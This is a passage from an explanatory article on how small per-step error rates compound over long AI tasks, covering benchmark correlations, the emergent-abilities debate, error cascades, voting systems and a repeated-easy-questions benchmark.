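The formula explained on average 71% of the variation for tests with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. The team had fitted the formula to these same scores, so it would probably do worse on new ones. Even at 71%, the formula will typically be off by about 11 points on a test whose scores have a standard deviation of 20 points.

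Some of the prediction errors followed a pattern by company. On SWE-Bench Verified, a programming test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected from its overall level and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google train their models for different things.

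They also tried to predict how long a task each model could complete, measured by how long it takes a person. For models left out of the fitting, the combined number explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of task length. GPQA alone explained 75%, and the median for single tests was 62%. SWE-Bench Verified did worse than guessing the average. A single test can predict performance on a different kind of work fairly well, but it is hard to know beforehand which test will.

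Predicting which of two models will do better is easier than predicting their scores. If scores are roughly bell-shaped and two tests correlate at $r$, the model that wins on one also wins on the other with probability

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}$$

If two tests correlate at 0.73, the average among the 12 tests that Ilić and Gignac used, the model that scores higher on one test has a 76% chance of also scoring higher on the other. The chance is 66% at a correlation of 0.47, which is the correlation between GSM8K and GPQA after Krakauer removed the effect of release date. It would be 50% if the scores were unrelated.

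The odds are worse among the leading models. The top ten in the ranking by Ho and colleagues were within about 0.2 units of one another, while GPT-4 and GPT-5 were about one unit apart. When models are that close overall, their order depends more on particular strengths and on luck with the questions. Long multiplication can't rank the leading models if they all get full marks, as they did in Mohsenvand's tests.

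## How errors on easy steps limit long chains of reasoning

Two models can look equally good at single sums and still differ greatly on a calculation that needs hundreds of them. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability $p$, that a mistake on one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake on another, and that the model never repairs a mistake. The probability of getting all $n$ steps right is then

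$$P = p^n$$

Setting $P$ to one half and taking logarithms gives the number of steps after which the model has probably slipped at least once:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps until the chance of success falls to half | Chance of getting 400 steps right |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | about 7 | almost none |
| 99% | about 69 | 2% |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 67% |
| 99.99% | about 6,931 | 96% |

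Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers by the standard method takes 400 single-digit products, so even a low error rate per step can spoil the result. Raising accuracy on single steps from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one point to a test score, but it makes the average run of steps before an error ten times as long. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that short tests can therefore make progress look slow when it isn't.

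Errors also compound in practical work. *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026) tested models on long computer tasks divided into segments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed a typical segment 88% of the time, and GLM-5.3-Flash 74%. Over six segments, their success rates fell to 47% and 16%.

In tests by Kreitner and colleagues, GPT-5 wrote an average of 8,749 tokens per problem and got 97.8% of the products right. This contradicts some researchers' reading of the formula, which is that language models can never write anything long and correct. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) sets out their argument that if 1% of tokens are wrong, a text of 100 tokens has only a 37% chance of being right, and the chance falls toward zero as the text gets longer. At that error rate, and without repairing any errors, GPT-5 would have had practically no chance of getting even one product right. Either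 its error rate was far lower or most of its errors did not affect the final answer.

### Errors that cluster and errors that get repaired

Mistakes often come in clusters. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of error on each step in half of its tasks and makes no errors in the other half. Its average accuracy is 99% per step, and it completes 57% of 100-step tasks without a mistake. If every step in every task had a 1% chance of error, it would complete only 37%.

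Some steps also matter more than others. In a written multiplication, the digits after "7 × 8 =" matter a great deal, while the word "so" hardly matters at all. *Beyond Exponential Decay* proposes separate error rates for $k$ key tokens and for the rest:

$$P \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{other}})^{n-k}$$

If only 20 tokens in a 1,000-token text are key, each with a 1% chance of error, and the rest are always right, the chance of success is 82%. Success then declines more slowly with length than if every token could be wrong, but it still declines, because a longer multiplication has more key digits.

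The simple formula can also be too optimistic. The small networks that Bai and colleagues trained on four-digit multiplication got about 80% of digits right. If the errors had been independent, they would have got all eight digits right about 17% of the time. They did so less than 1% of the time, because nearly every answer had a mistake in the middle digits.

Fixing mistakes can help as much as avoiding them. If a model makes errors on 1% of steps but catches and fixes 90% of them, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and it can take about 693 steps instead of 69 before the chance of an uncorrected error reaches 50%. A proof checker can catch errors, but this is harder for models without such outside help. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) points out that a model has to notice an error, find where it is, and correct it, and that it may be good at one of these and bad at another.

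The timing of a mistake may matter too. *Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (2025) inserted errors into models' written reasoning and found that late errors did more damage than identical early ones. Part of the reason may be that a model has more chance to detect an early error before it answers.

Because of these complications, *Benchmarking the Residual* (Peng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) recommends using $p^n$ as a baseline. In its example, a coding agent that makes each of four separate repairs correctly 80% of the time should complete all four about 41% of the time. If it completes all four only 10% of the time, something about the long task is making the steps harder, such as damage from its own earlier changes. If it does better than 41%, it may be recovering from mistakes.

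Peng and colleagues cite a real case in which the steps did get harder. On a test called ChainSWE, agents fixed 58.9% of software bugs when each bug came with correct code, but only 36.5% when they had to build on their own earlier changes. These are success rates per bug, so having more bugs to fix can't explain the drop.

### Why arithmetic can seem to appear suddenly

In the early 2020s, small versions of GPT-3 got almost no multi-digit sums right, while the largest version got many. Researchers called such skills "emergent abilities", meaning that they were absent in small models, present in large ones and hard to predict from the small ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that the jump came mainly from how the answers were scored.

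A five-digit answer counts as right only if all five digits are right. If digits are independent, the probability is $p^5$, where $p$ is now the accuracy per digit:

| Accuracy per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.5 | 3% |
| 60% | 2.0 | 8% |
| 70% | 1.5 | 17% |
| 80% | 1.0 | 33% |
| 90% | 0.5 | 59% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The number of wrong digits falls by the same amount in each row, but the share of answers that are entirely correct barely changes at first and then rises sharply.

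Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on four versions of GPT-3, with between 350 million and 175 billion weights, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models when they marked each answer as right or wrong, but improved smoothly when they counted how many tokens would need changing, adding or removing in the same answers. With more test problems, they found that even the smallest model got more whole answers right than guessing would. They acknowledge that digits are not really independent, but accuracy still fell with answer length roughly as the formula predicts.

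Jason Wei, who had helped to popularise the idea of emergent abilities, replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that users need the whole answer to be right. He gives the example of 15 + 23, where only 38 is correct, and says that any partial credit for other answers would be arbitrary. Counting wrong digits can be misleading. The answer 1042 to 47 × 86 has only one wrong digit, but it is 3,000 too low.

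A company that needs correct invoices should count correct invoices, while a researcher who wants to know whether a skill is developing should also check how many individual digits are right. Wei accepted that a smooth measure would be very useful if it could predict when models would start getting whole answers right, but had seen no substantial evidence that one could.

Scoring doesn't explain every jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small addition networks that differed only in their random settings, and found that their results still fell into two separate groups under a measure without an all-or-nothing cutoff. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found that scores on two sets of exam questions began to rise only after training reached a certain point, even with smooth measures.

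### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested how long a model can keep doing a task it already knows how to do. They gave models a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model got one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. If the first two words stood for 17 and −40, the correct totals would be 17 and then −23. The model didn't have to plan or remember any facts from training.

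When answering directly, all but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. At a constant error rate, that would mean about 95% accuracy per step, well below its accuracy on the first step. The model therefore became less accurate on later steps, even though the sums were no harder.

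Two possible reasons were the growing length of the conversation and the mistakes in it. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and chose how many were wrong. They checked whether the model correctly added the next number to the total it had been given, so a wrong total did not automatically count as another error.

By turn 100, many models were less accurate than at the start, even when all the earlier answers were correct. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this problem, but they too became less accurate when more of the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that earlier mistakes have this effect because models are trained to continue text in a likely way, and a text full of mistakes is likely to contain more.

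Written reasoning removed this effect in the Qwen3 models tested. They were about as accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong, possibly because they worked out each new step without referring back to those answers. Telling models to check their totals worked less well. It helped Gemma models at first, but the checks used up the space they had for text, and Qwen3 models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

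In another test, the models got all the words at once and had to give the final total. Without written steps, even very large models could not reliably add more than six numbers. With long reasoning, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If errors were independent and never corrected, these figures would mean about one error in 9,800 steps for GPT-5, one in 1,900 for Claude and one in 540 for Gemini, so all three would score nearly full marks on a test of single additions.

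These models date from 2025, and the task is much simpler than most real work. But the experiment shows that a model can fail at a long task without failing at planning, because the researchers supplied the plan. It doesn't settle whether keeping an accurate total is itself part of reasoning, a question that also divided researchers over the Tower of Hanoi.

### A million correct moves

A system can also keep each step separate and check it before going on. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* did this with the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves. The system used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't produce long reasoning. Each call gave the model a general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. It did not receive the rest of the history, so old mistakes could not lead to new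 ones.

The system asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it was three votes ahead of any other. If the model is right with probability $p$ and all its wrong votes go to the same rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}$$

where $k$ is the required lead. With $p$ at 99.9% and a lead of three, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, which gives a 99.9% chance of completing the puzzle. Without voting, the same model would have practically no chance. With $p$ at 99%, the chance with voting would be only about 34%, though a larger lead would raise it. The lead needed grows very slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of moves.

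Voting works only if the model doesn't keep making the same mistake. In two trial runs on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, the model never got the same move wrong twice. But in the full run, a few moves were much harder than the rest, and one took 18 rounds to settle. The system also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, since these were more often wrong. Discarding them helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which the first two votes were both wrong.

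The result shows that a model that makes an error about once in a thousand moves can be part of a system that makes a million moves without error. It doesn't show that the system could have discovered the strategy, because the researchers supplied it. The method also needs a task that someone can split into small steps with answers that are easy to compare. The Tower of Hanoi is simple to split this way, but a proof that nobody has found yet is much harder.

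### Easy questions, sixteen times

Small error rates also matter when people use a model repeatedly for easy tasks. In November 2026, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues from Google DeepMind and other parts of Google published *Humanity's First Exam* to test this. It has 544 questions in 136 families, each with four versions of the same basic task. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Others involve sorting lists, editing strings of letters or following strict instructions. Only three families are plain arithmetic.

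The team tested 18 models without tools and asked each question six times. From these results, they estimated the chance that a model would answer all four versions correctly four times each, making 16 correct answers in all. If a model got $c$ of the six attempts at a question right, the chance that four attempts drawn from those six were all right is

$$\binom{c}{4} \Big/ \binom{6}{4}$$

A model that gets five out of six right therefore scores only one third on that question. The score for the family is the product of the figures for its four versions. The table shows six of the models, with all figures in percent.

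| Model | Right on one try | Right on all 16 | All 16, maths and algorithmic | All 16, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8 | 92.4 | 98.3 | 90.2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6 | 80.5 | 97.5 | 69.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4 | 73.7 | 83.3 | 62.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2 | 63.0 | 75.2 | 51.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8 | 25.6 | 30.0 | 21.3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7 | 18.6 | 46.5 | 4.1 |

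GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are less than seven points apart on a single try but 29 points apart when all 16 tries must be correct. If errors were independent, the gap would be even wider, with GPT-6.2 Astra at 70% and Claude Opus 5.5 at 23%. Both scored much higher because their errors clustered on particular questions. Giving GPT-6.2 Astra four tries at each question would raise its score only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so it nearly always failed the same questions.

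Kelly and colleagues conclude that leading models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they almost always got at least one of the 16 answers right, which is a low bar. On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, which are hard to call occasional slips. But failing one version of a task was a poor predictor of whether a model would fail the other three, which is evidence against a general inability to do that kind of task. In one family of spatial questions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version, while the other three versions caused few problems.

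About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in seeing, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction, according to Claude Fable 5.2, which sorted the errors by cause. A second model, Gemini 4 Carbon, put the share at 72%. The smallest models made most of the slips in simple text procedures. In 42 of the 132 slips, the model worked out the right result and then wrote a different final answer.

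More thinking helped much more on procedural questions than on visual ones. When the team reduced Gemini 4 Carbon's thinking from high to low, its score for all 16 fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision. Gemini 4 Neon's score on maths and algorithmic questions hardly changed, going from 97.5% to 95.8%. The low setting may restrict some models more than others, since Neon still used an average of 787 thinking tokens at that setting and Carbon used 29.

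People made mistakes on these questions too. Four people, working with pen and paper, answered one version from each of 315 candidate families and got 80.3% right. The team then dropped every family that fewer than three of the four had answered correctly, along with others that had unclear wording or similar faults. On the remaining 136 families, the four had got 90.8% right. They answered each question only once, so there is no human score for getting all 16 right.

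People and models also had difficulty with different kinds of question. People scored lowest on maths and algorithmic questions (76%) and highest on vision (84%), while models scored 98% on maths and algorithmic questions and 83% on vision. Across 19 narrower categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. Models were scored on the final questions and people on the larger set of candidate questions, so only the order of difficulty is comparable.

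The team chose questions that models had already failed, so the scores don't show how often models fail ordinary easy questions. Each original question had to cause at least one mistake when five models tried it four times each, and each new version had to cause at least one among seven models. Of the 18 models in the main comparison, 16 came out after the team had finished collecting questions, but the team still used answers from tested models to check the questions for faults and to decide which of the five versions in each family to drop.
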